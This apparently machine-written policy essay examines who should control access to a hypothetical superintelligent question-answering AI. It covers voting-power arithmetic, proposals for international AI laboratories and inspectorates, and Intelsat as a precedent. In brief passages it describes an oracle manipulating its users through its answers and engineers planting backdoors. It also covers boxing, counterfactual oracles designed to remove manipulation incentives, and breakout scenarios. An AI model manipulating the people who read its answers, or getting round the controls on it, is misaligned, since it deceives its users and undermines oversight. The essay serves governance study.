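# International and national control of access to a superintelligent question-answerer

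## A shared question-answerer and the decisions its owners must make

A question-answerer, or oracle, is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Most writing on the subject concerns a superintelligent oracle, one far better than the best people in almost every field. Some writers think no single government or company should decide who may question such a system. They suggest as models organizations that states already run together, such as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Others would give the decision to a national committee. Here, "controlling body" means the consortium, agency or committee that decides who may ask questions and who sees the answers.

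Nobody has built a superintelligent question-answerer. The most capable AI models of 2026 are mostly agents that run programs, search the web and carry out long tasks with software tools. A developer who wanted a system that only answers questions would have to choose that design and give up those abilities. Evidence on how a controlling body might behave therefore has to come from institutions that have shared, rationed or withheld other powerful things.

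### How answers confer power

People first argued for oracles on grounds of safety. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared them with genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which pursue broad goals in the world without waiting for commands. He explained that the main attraction of an oracle is that its builders can box it, which means cutting it off from the world except for the channel that carries questions in and answers out.

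An oracle that only answers questions can still change the world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that even a perfectly boxed system acts through what people do with its answers. They worried that the machine would manipulate its users. But people can also use the answers for their own purposes, and an oracle that works exactly as its builders intended will help whoever is allowed to ask.

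Bostrom observes that someone without a genie can ask an oracle for the easiest way to get a command carried out, and then follow the instructions. The oracle could even write the source code for a genie. Restricting its answers to "yes" and "no" would slow its owner down but hardly limit what they could do, because a patient user can ask whether the first symbol of the code is a zero, then ask the same about the second, and so on to the end.

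Bostrom argues on page 148 of the book that an oracle would be a source of immense power and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome every rival. The operator might have no legitimate claim to that power and might not use it for the common good. A later essay, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), considers superintelligence in general and describes how the holder of such a lead could forcibly stop all other AI programmes or subvert the political and military authorities of its own country. Both texts describe what would follow if a system reached this level, but neither offers evidence that one would. A plan for joint control has to start from the assumption that one will, since a weaker system would hardly need such a plan.

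Bostrom added that using an oracle could harm the operator too. He also wrote that the protocol for deciding which questions people ask, in which order, and how they report and spread the answers "could be of great significance", but he did not elaborate. Order matters because answers accumulate. If one member first asks how to build a better oracle of its own, the other members' turns may be worth little by the time they come.

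The spread of answers matters for a different reason, which is that some answers change the facts they describe. A member who reads such an answer a day before the others can act before the facts change. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the effect with a small simulation, in which they trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network learned to predict perfectly as long as nobody saw its forecasts. When investors and customers did see them, each company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, ended up with 7.8. The researchers chose those percentages themselves, so the result doesn't measure anything about real markets.

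### What opposed groups can agree on

Rival states might at least agree on what kind of oracle to build, even if its value to the operator leads them to compete over it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, gave a reason for this in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). He argued that libertarians, communists, nationalists, religious groups and environmentalists would build different autonomous AIs, because each group would have to give the machine most of its own values to consider it safe. But they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately, so they could agree on its design.

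Armstrong tried to estimate roughly how much harder it is to build a safe autonomous AI than a safe oracle. He compared how much would have to be specified for each, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A full account of what any one group values would be very long. The instruction "Stay confined and answer truthfully" is short by comparison, though hard to make precise. By this estimate, a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build, but Armstrong advised readers not to take the calculation too literally.

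States that jointly own a question-answerer must first agree on its specification, which they can do without settling any question of religion, economics or territory. Engineers from rival countries could test the same system and check the same sample of answers. Each government would also have a selfish reason to want the tests done well, since deceptive answers would endanger everyone who relies on them.

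However, the agreement covers less than it seems to. Bostrom noted that an oracle which takes open-ended questions needs some way to rank the many truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are. He also raised the idea of an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts catastrophic consequences, under some rough definition of catastrophe. One government may consider the fall of its own regime a catastrophe, while another considers it a liberation. If the builders include a refusal rule, they must therefore deal with part of the dispute over values in the design.

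Better design cannot settle the owners' remaining disagreements, such as whether one state may ask the machine how to find another's submarines. Two states could disagree about this even if both were sure that the machine tells the truth. Accuracy makes the dispute worse, because a trusted answer is more useful to the state that receives it.

On this point, Bostrom's comparison of the three types reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong's. Genies and oracles both give enormous power to whoever controls them. A sovereign, he suggested, could be built to give no person or group special influence over the outcome and to resist later tampering. Its builders might also reach a consensus more easily, because they could tell it to pursue whatever is fair without knowing in advance what that is. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong's is about agreeing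 on a specification and Bostrom's is about agreeing on an outcome. A sovereign would remove the need for a controlling body only if somebody first solved the problem of giving a machine the right goals, which oracles are meant to postpone. States that choose an oracle would still have to make the political decisions themselves, and would still need rules.

### The decisions a controlling body faces

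Proposals for an international AI laboratory or agency address only some of the following questions. Any body that runs a shared oracle will have to answer all of them, if only by default.

- Who may ask? The right could belong to member governments alone, or extend to companies, universities, private citizens and countries outside the arrangement.
- How will the body ration questions? This is query allocation, the rule that divides a limited number of questions or a limited amount of computing time. Safety may tighten the limit. Bostrom suggested loading a single question, shutting the system down after the answer and resetting it for the next, and he warned against putting too many questions to an oracle that people do not trust.
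- Which questions will it bar? A civilian-only rule would exclude those whose answers serve military purposes. Bostrom's trick of extracting a program one symbol at a time shows a weakness in any such rule: a committee that judges each question separately may approve every step of a series that it would have refused as a whole.
- Who sees the answers? They could go to the asker, to all members or to the public. Each choice gives different people a head start.
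- Who votes, with how many votes, and how large a majority does a decision need?
- Who shares the benefits? An answer may become a medicine, a patent or a new industry. Members can make a benefit-sharing pledge, a promise to give others a share before anyone knows what the share will be worth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, took it as given that states, firms and other groups disagree about how to divide benefits and responsibilities.
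- What happens when a member leaves? It takes with it retained knowledge: the answers it has seen, the methods it has learned and the people it has trained. If it also has the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, it needs only enough computing power to run a copy. A breakout occurs when a member turns such gains into a capability of its own faster than the others can respond.

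Technical safety requirements can settle some of these decisions before politicians consider them. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns its reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system checks it against events. On all other occasions the oracle shuts down unrewarded before people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. After one of the hidden answers, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and tailor its answer to a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A consortium using the design would therefore need to know what all its members were asking, so it could not give governments the promise they would want, that their questions would stay secret from everyone.

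### Votes, thresholds and vetoes

The voting rule needs closer attention than the others because the members will use it to settle the rest. Many international bodies use weighted voting, in which members hold unequal numbers of votes, usually in proportion to money, use or economic size. A proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a threshold. A member's share of the votes is not a reliable measure of its power. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) gave the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. If a simple majority decides, any two members can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so all three have the same power.

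Suppose three members own an oracle. A holds 50 votes, B holds 30 and C holds 20, and a decision needs 60. A and B can pass a decision with 80 votes, and A and C can pass one with 70, but B and C have only 50 between them. A therefore holds a veto, the power to block a decision alone, although the charter does not grant one. In general, a member has a veto when all the other votes together fall short of the threshold. A still needs a partner to pass anything, so it is not a dictator.

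The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced in 1965, quantifies such observations. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* calculates it by listing every winning group, counting how often each member is critical, meaning that the group would lose without them, and dividing each member's count by the total for all members. At a threshold of 60, the winning groups are AB, AC and ABC. A is critical in all three, B only in AB, and C only in AC, because ABC would still win if either B or C left. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so A has 3/5 of the power, and B and C have 1/5 each, even though B has 50% more votes than C.

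| Votes needed | Winning groups | Members with a veto | Banzhaf shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | AB, AC, ABC | A | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 75 | AB, ABC | A and B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 90 | ABC | A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Suppose the members raise the threshold to 75, perhaps believing that a larger majority protects the weak. A and C, with 70 votes between them, can no longer pass a proposal. Every proposal now needs both A and B, so each of them has a veto and C can never change an outcome. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Weighted Voting* call a member in C's position a dummy. C still has a fifth of the votes, and may still be paying a fifth of the costs. Only B gains power from the higher threshold. At 90 votes C regains influence because every decision needs all three members, but any one of them can then paralyse the body. Of the eight ways in which three members can divide between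 yes and no, three pass a proposal at 60, two at 75 and one at 90.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when no decision passes. If the rules forbid every question until the members approve it, A can use its veto to block questions from B and C. If the rules allow every question until the members bar it, the same veto lets A ask whatever it likes, because the others cannot pass a ban without A's vote. A charter that sets the voting weights and threshold but leaves this default vague does not settle which of these powers a veto gives.

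### Formal and informal capture

A controlling body is captured when it serves the interests of one or a few members instead of its stated purpose. Capture is formal when a member gets its way through the rules, by using its votes, its veto or its right to appoint officials. An outsider can often see this danger in advance by reading the charter and doing the arithmetic above.

Informal capture works through means other than the voting rule. The Banzhaf calculation treats all combinations of yes and no votes as equally likely, which assumes that members decide independently. Napel notes that in an actual decision the voting rule may matter less than alliances, strategic and rhetorical skill or personal friendships. If C depends on A for its defence, A in practice controls 70 votes, and at a threshold of 60 it can win any vote without B. A member can also gain influence by hosting the machine,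 supplying most of the engineers, or making it known that it will leave and take its money if a vote goes against it. The voting records of the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council show how much formal and informal influence can differ.

An oracle's builders could make it accept questions only from a designated authority, but Bostrom observed that a third party might corrupt or blackmail that authority. He also described how voters could lose control through a chain of delegation that runs from a politician to a department, to a contractor, and finally to a technician who rewrites a line of the system's goals at night. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* likewise warns of a backdoor, a hidden means of access that an engineer or an outside attacker could insert. Redistributing votes would not protect B and C against a member that had a backdoor. They would need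 their own people where the system runs, with the right to inspect the code and the skill to understand it.

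## Proposals for an international AI laboratory or inspectorate

An international body for advanced AI could build a system, inspect the systems that others build, or decide who may use one. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want a body that builds, and people who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want one that inspects. Neither role by itself determines who has access. An inspector can certify that a company's oracle is safe without gaining the right to use it, and a laboratory can build an oracle for its members while a rival builds a better one elsewhere.

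### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. States would create the consortium by treaty. The United States and China might champion it with an initial coalition, but they would have to promise early that every other country could join.

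The treaty would make rival projects illegal. Its signatories would order cloud-computing companies to refuse to host the training of any model that takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new monitoring within each country, because the companies already track the size of the jobs they run. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules.

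This limit was low even for 2023. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. MAGIC would start from models at about GPT-4's level and try to build provably safe ones with the same abilities. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, and stop and wait for new ideas if it failed.

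Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the laboratory to be among the most secure places on Earth, with no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for disclosing secrets and promise not to join similar projects after they left. A neutral country such as Singapore could host it. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. This is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union during those years. A consortium would also have to admit scientists from the states most likely to spy on it.

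Member states would have few rights inside the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted many states to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. They expected states to join even without access to that research, because members would gain economically and be safer. The first products would be scientific results, perhaps new medicines, which cost almost nothing to copy and so could be shared with every member. The laboratory would check each result for danger before releasing it.

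The proposal contains no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), another outline of MAGIC, leaves "world leaders and AI experts" to determine when an innovation is safe and beneficial. The gap is serious because nothing would leave the laboratory without approval. A state that could block approvals could keep an answer from everyone else, even if its own scientists at the laboratory had already read it. The other members could not turn to a rival laboratory, because they would have outlawed all of them. They would also struggle to punish the strongest member, the United States. A halt to chip exports would cripple a small signatory but would be less effective against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

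### Laboratories that would compete

Other plans include no ban. Members would pool money to build their own system, while American and Chinese developers carried on as before.

Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Juijn and colleagues proposed that the European Union spend €30–35 billion over three years on an AI institution. The money would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, spread over no more than five sites, and pay some 3,000 staff. The plan borrows CERN's name and its pooled budget, but its aims are partly commercial. The institution would look for more trustworthy kinds of AI and earn income from licences and paid access.

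*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's follow-up, describes how the members would run the institution. The first members would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A Member Representative Board would protect the institution's mission. Two independent expert boards would give public feedback, one on the mission and the other on scaling and deployment, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. Companies would help pay for the work, which creates another way the institution could be captured. Juijn and colleagues warned that some companies might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and asked the leadership to prevent this.

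Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, addressed "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computers but are too small to keep up with the leaders alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Countries other than the United States and China can rely on foreign systems, whose owners may degrade the service or cut it off, or they can use less AI and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues argued that a joint project would let them avoid both.

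They were encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people born in those countries who now work in California, so the project would have to persuade many of them to move.

The blueprint has no voting rule either. An appointed leadership would make decisions quickly, overseen by member governments. Members could contribute money, computers, data or people, and would receive licensing rights in proportion. The project would not inspect or restrain anyone else. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that access to enough computing power means, in practice, access to American chips, so the project would depend on a competitor. Washington would have no vote, and therefore no power in a Banzhaf calculation, but it could stop the project from growing by refusing export licences.

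Bostrom's Open Global Investment model replaces the treaty body with wide international shareholding in the companies that build the system. In an ordinary company votes follow shares, so one holder with 51 per cent decides everything that needs a simple majority, and the other shareholders have no say in those decisions, however many countries they come from. Shares also give their holders a right to profits but not to the system's answers. The government of the country where the company operates could still order it to turn foreign customers away. A draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill is modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organization whose members held investment shares under a treaty.

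### Inspectors, limits and a halt

An inspectorate would oversee AI systems that others build. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, proposed an authority like the IAEA for every project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would be exempt. The three also mentioned coordinating the leading developers through a joint project run by major governments or an agreed cap on how fast AI capability may grow each year.

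They wanted the authority to concentrate on the risk of human extinction and to leave other matters, including what an AI may say, to individual countries. If that rule applied to an oracle, each government could decide which answers its own citizens may read. The authority could keep an oracle from the public by restricting its deployment, but the three did not say who could then use it. They thought that people around the world should decide democratically what limits to set on AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

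OpenAI has since asked for an international body that could slow AI development, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published a further plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described it as a call for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

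Constantin noted that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. An inspectorate would supply all three. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI accepting that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. If each company interprets them for itself, the most cautious one will still fall behind, which OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

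*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors enforce a halt to superintelligence development, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

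To enforce the ban, the coalition would have to find existing AI chips as well as track new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. States that pursued superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then action to disrupt their projects.

The coalition would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and soon afterwards anyone could train it without approval. One large discovery could make this happen sooner. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

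An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. If each has one vote, neither can pass anything without the other, whether decisions require a majority or consensus. If a third state joined under majority rule, it could side with one superpower against the other, so both would lose their vetoes. Under consensus, they would keep their vetoes and the new member would gain one too. Scher and colleagues want to limit the number of parties whose consent is needed to change the agreement, but they also hope that almost every country will join, so a few members would make the rules for most of the coalition.

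### Who would be allowed to ask

The proposals have much more to say about who builds AI than about who may use it.

| Plan | Who decides | Builds a system | Checks or stops rivals | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Treaty members, with no voting rule | Yes | Bans them | Vetted results for all members |
| CERN for AI | Board of member representatives | Yes | No, but assesses reported risks | Open research, licences and paid use, with a restricted upper tier |
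| Bridge-power project | Member governments and appointed leaders, with no voting rule | Yes | No | Founders choose |
| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Not stated | Only in a separate option | Inspects them and can restrict deployment | Left to developers and countries, within those restrictions |
| OpenAI's limits (2026) | Not stated | No | Asks companies to accept limits | Not the subject |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Council, initially the United States and China | No | Bans them and monitors chips | Existing models stay in use |

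Abecassis and colleagues list the main options. The founding members could license their models, run them centrally and give every member access, release them openly, or combine these methods. For an oracle, this choice would settle many of the other questions about access. If a licence includes the model weights, a government can ask about anything in secret and keep its copy if it leaves the project. A central operator can ration questions and refuse some of them, but it also sees what each government wants to know. Open release would end the controlling body's influence over access. Abecassis and colleagues assume a licence for illustration and leave the decision to the founders. They count stronger armed forces among the benefits, so their project would be unlikely to adopt a civilian-only rule.

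Juijn and colleagues come closest to proposing a set of access rules. They divide their institution's work into two tiers. Most research would be in the lower tier, where companies and academics could take part and firms could build products that send requests to a model over the internet. The upper tier would contain sensitive defensive work and models with dangerous abilities. Governments that wanted upper-tier research would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, and applicants from outside the EU might also have to meet requirements on freedom and the rule of law.

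These tests screen models and governments, but they don't address harmful questions from a trusted member. The rule-of-law test also requires someone to judge who passes, and existing members would have a financial reason to find fault with an applicant whose companies compete with theirs.

MAGIC would instead apply its controls to the results. But a committee would have to read a dangerous answer before deciding to withhold it, and in a consortium, its members would come from several countries and might tell their governments what they had read.

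Scher and colleagues propose restricting training because, once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm in use, governments must also control its use, which requires more invasive measures. A shared oracle would be such a model from its first day. Inspectors can enforce a training ban by counting chips and examining what they are doing, but to police an oracle they would have to read governments' questions. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt, so a shared system could still come after their agreement.

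### Speed, security and political will

Critics often complain that international projects are slow, and the people proposing these ones partly agree. Abecassis and colleagues admit that long searches for consensus have hampered some earlier projects, and they would let the appointed leaders act on their own within limits set by governments. Juijn and colleagues would hire well-known scientists and an experienced builder of data centres, probably from one of the large technology companies. Both proposals would shift decisions from member states to managers. That may be acceptable in a laboratory that sells software, but with a superintelligent oracle, a government might learn about an important answer only after the managers had acted on it.

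The laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose could work slowly without being overtaken, because they would ban its competitors. They concede that a single institution may find fewer good ideas than many independent ones. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to secure. Their argument depends on the ban covering the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

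Security is harder when the owners distrust one another. Juijn and colleagues use a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They call for levels 3 to 4 in their upper tier. Level 4 should defeat most routine operations by leading states, but a superintelligent oracle would not be a routine target. Juijn and colleagues accept that the institution may need level 5 as its systems become more valuable.

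The comparison with CERN raises another difficulty. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* praises CERN for bringing scientists together and then sending them back to their own institutions, which spreads knowledge through every member state. This benefits particle physics, but an oracle consortium that did the same would be training staff for its members' national projects. MAGIC would therefore forbid its scientists to take similar jobs. A company might obey this ban, but a government that wanted its own oracle would have little reason to enforce it against its own citizens.

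Inspection can also leak secrets. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their agreement, but think it is worth accepting to avoid a race. They also discuss a more basic objection, that the agreement leaves the chips in existence. A state that broke the rules could use them to attempt a breakout before others could react. Destroying the chips and the factories would delay such an attempt by perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still keep them, because people could then go on using safe AI and governments might accept the agreement. They rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout.

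Political will is the weakest point of the stricter plans. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave feasibility aside, although they imagine that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty. Scher and colleagues say that the will does not exist. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and believe that leaders would go further if they understood the danger. In their view, even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to justify doing so. They may be right about what governments ought to do, but a government that accepts the danger might still not trust its rival to stop. That trust would have to come from the verification system, parts of which, such as tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips, still need development.

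Some people fear that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people will control it. Their proposed agreement would prevent that while the halt lasted, but it would not determine who should control a system built afterwards.

The bridge-power project needs much less agreement, since neither superpower has to join. Abecassis and colleagues add that it would leave its members with computers, data and trained people even if it never caught up with the leaders. But it also controls much less, because if an American company built a superintelligent oracle first, the members would have a weaker system of their own and no say over the stronger one.

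### Where governments stand

The United States rejected global governance of AI in February 2026, but in September it agreed to hold a dialogue with China on the subject. A dialogue doesn't require either government to let anyone inspect data centres or forbid training runs, so the agreement does little to bring about the council that MIRI's researchers have in mind. Also in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin reported. In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body.

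European leaders have shown more interest in a joint laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a European AI Research Council to pool resources as CERN does. The Commission has since announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission* argued that RAISE could become the research hub of the think tank's proposed institution if the Commission designed it properly. The opinion piece in Science|Business argued that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs, and pointed out that CERN concentrates its people, money and equipment in one place.

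## Intelsat and the plan to copy it for advanced AI

Unlike most plans for a joint AI laboratory, William MacAskill's includes a voting rule, which he adapted from Intelsat, the treaty organization that built and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States held a majority of Intelsat's votes when the organization began in 1964 and gave up that majority nine years later.

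### A majority written into the treaty

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the research organization Forethought, explains the appeal of the satellites. The United States trailed the Soviet Union in spaceflight but led in this technology, and it hoped to win over developing countries by connecting them. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, but officials expected it to serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore set up COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

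European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realized they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc to get better terms. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Votes would be based on each member's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

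Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. The treaty's annex, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0 per cent, and with that figure the shares of the 19 prospective members add up to exactly 100. Britain had the next largest share, at 8.4 per cent. Later members could take up to 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. This could reduce the American share to 83 per cent of 61.0, which is 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the minimum as 50.5 per cent, but a starting share of 60.1 would have fallen to 49.9, below a majority.

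Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and the charges for use, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which at first meant a total of 73.5. The other members had 39 points between them, so the United States could veto these measures but could not pass them without allies. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 points, so at least four more points had to come from Europe. If members failed to agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, and the United States could then pass them with the votes of just the three non-European allies.

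This threshold rose with the vote of the largest member, so the United States would have needed allies however large its share became. Under a fixed two-thirds rule, a member that reached 67 per cent could have decided everything alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. They may have found good compromises, or the smaller members may have seen no point in forcing votes they would lose.

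COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, selected contractors and operated the network. The governing committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000, but its members relied on COMSAT for much of the information they needed to judge them. The treaty obliged COMSAT to supply whatever the members needed to do their job.

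Dividing satellite capacity among members was not one of the 14 protected decisions. The committee had to meet members' requests as far as feasible and give "due consideration" to their shares, but a simple majority could decide the division. The United States could therefore have decided alone how much of the system each ally used.

### Why the United States gave it up

The 1964 treaty was explicitly temporary. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference on them. According to Forethought, every side expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to negotiate again when they were stronger. American negotiators agreed to renegotiate in exchange for control in the early years, and tried to make those years last as long as possible.

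US officials were in a hurry because they wanted a quick success in space and feared that new transatlantic cables, planned for 1966, would make satellites unprofitable. They cared most about the decisions that members would take early, above all the type of satellite. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the Earth, so it can work with simpler and cheaper ground stations, which poorer countries were more likely to afford. Once such a network existed, later votes mattered less to the United States.

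The United States also needed other countries' consent. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body allocated the radio frequencies, with one vote per nation. The United States hoped to impress these countries, and imposing a system on them would have defeated that purpose. Intelsat covered the world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and by then the United States had most of what it wanted from its majority.

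The permanent agreement, signed in 1971, took effect in February 1973. No member of the board of governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). If one governor had 50 per cent and there were 20 others, each of the 20 would gain half a percentage point.

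A proposal could pass if at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes supported it. The United States could block a proposal under this rule, because the other governors might hold only 60 per cent of the votes. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of how many votes they held. To block it under that rule, the United States needed three other governors to oppose it too. COMSAT's contract as manager was to end after six years. Members could set up separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, which could only make recommendations.

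A separate meeting later set the general rules for sharing capacity, with one vote per member and a two-thirds majority required. The board proposed these rules and applied them. A shared oracle could copy this arrangement by giving members votes on budgets and construction in proportion to the money they contributed, but equal votes on query allocation.

Intelsat's method of calculating votes would transfer less well. Under the permanent agreement, a member that used the satellites more had to invest more, and so gained votes. If votes in an oracle consortium rose with use, each government would have a reason to ask as many questions as it could, and the one that asked most would gain influence over the rules for asking.

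### From treaty organization to company

Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted more than a decade. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, President Reagan decided in 1984 that more competition would serve the national interest. New satellite companies soon complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages, because it was an intergovernmental body and its owners included telecommunications companies in the countries where the newcomers wanted to sell. The new companies called for Intelsat to be privatized.

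Many of Intelsat's investors were unhappy too. GAO's *Competition in International Satellite Communications* records their view that Intelsat's intergovernmental structure and its duty to serve every country without price discrimination made it hard to compete. Fibre-optic cables were taking over international telephone traffic. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to win over developing countries with satellite links.

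Congress passed the ORBIT Act in 2000. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, the law mandated Intelsat's privatization and set criteria for it. The FCC found that Intelsat's plan met the law's requirements, and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. GAO reported that Intelsat's own decision-makers had come to favour privatization because they expected it to speed up business decisions. Even so, Congress had set terms for an organization in which the United States could cast at most 40 per cent of the votes.

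The cap did not limit the power that the United States had through its market, its regulators and, earlier, its rockets. A 1965 presidential memorandum prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979. US control over exports of AI chips would give the country similar power over the bridge-power project.

### MacAskill's version

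MacAskill proposes "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and then superintelligence. He does not propose a pure question-answerer, but the plan's voting rules could also govern one.

The founders would be the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, which must not train frontier models without permission or attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages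 to other countries, companies and individuals. China could join by buying a share.

Like Intelsat, the project would contract out the technical work, perhaps to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Members would need its approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. MacAskill wants the project, like MAGIC, to have no competitors, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments.

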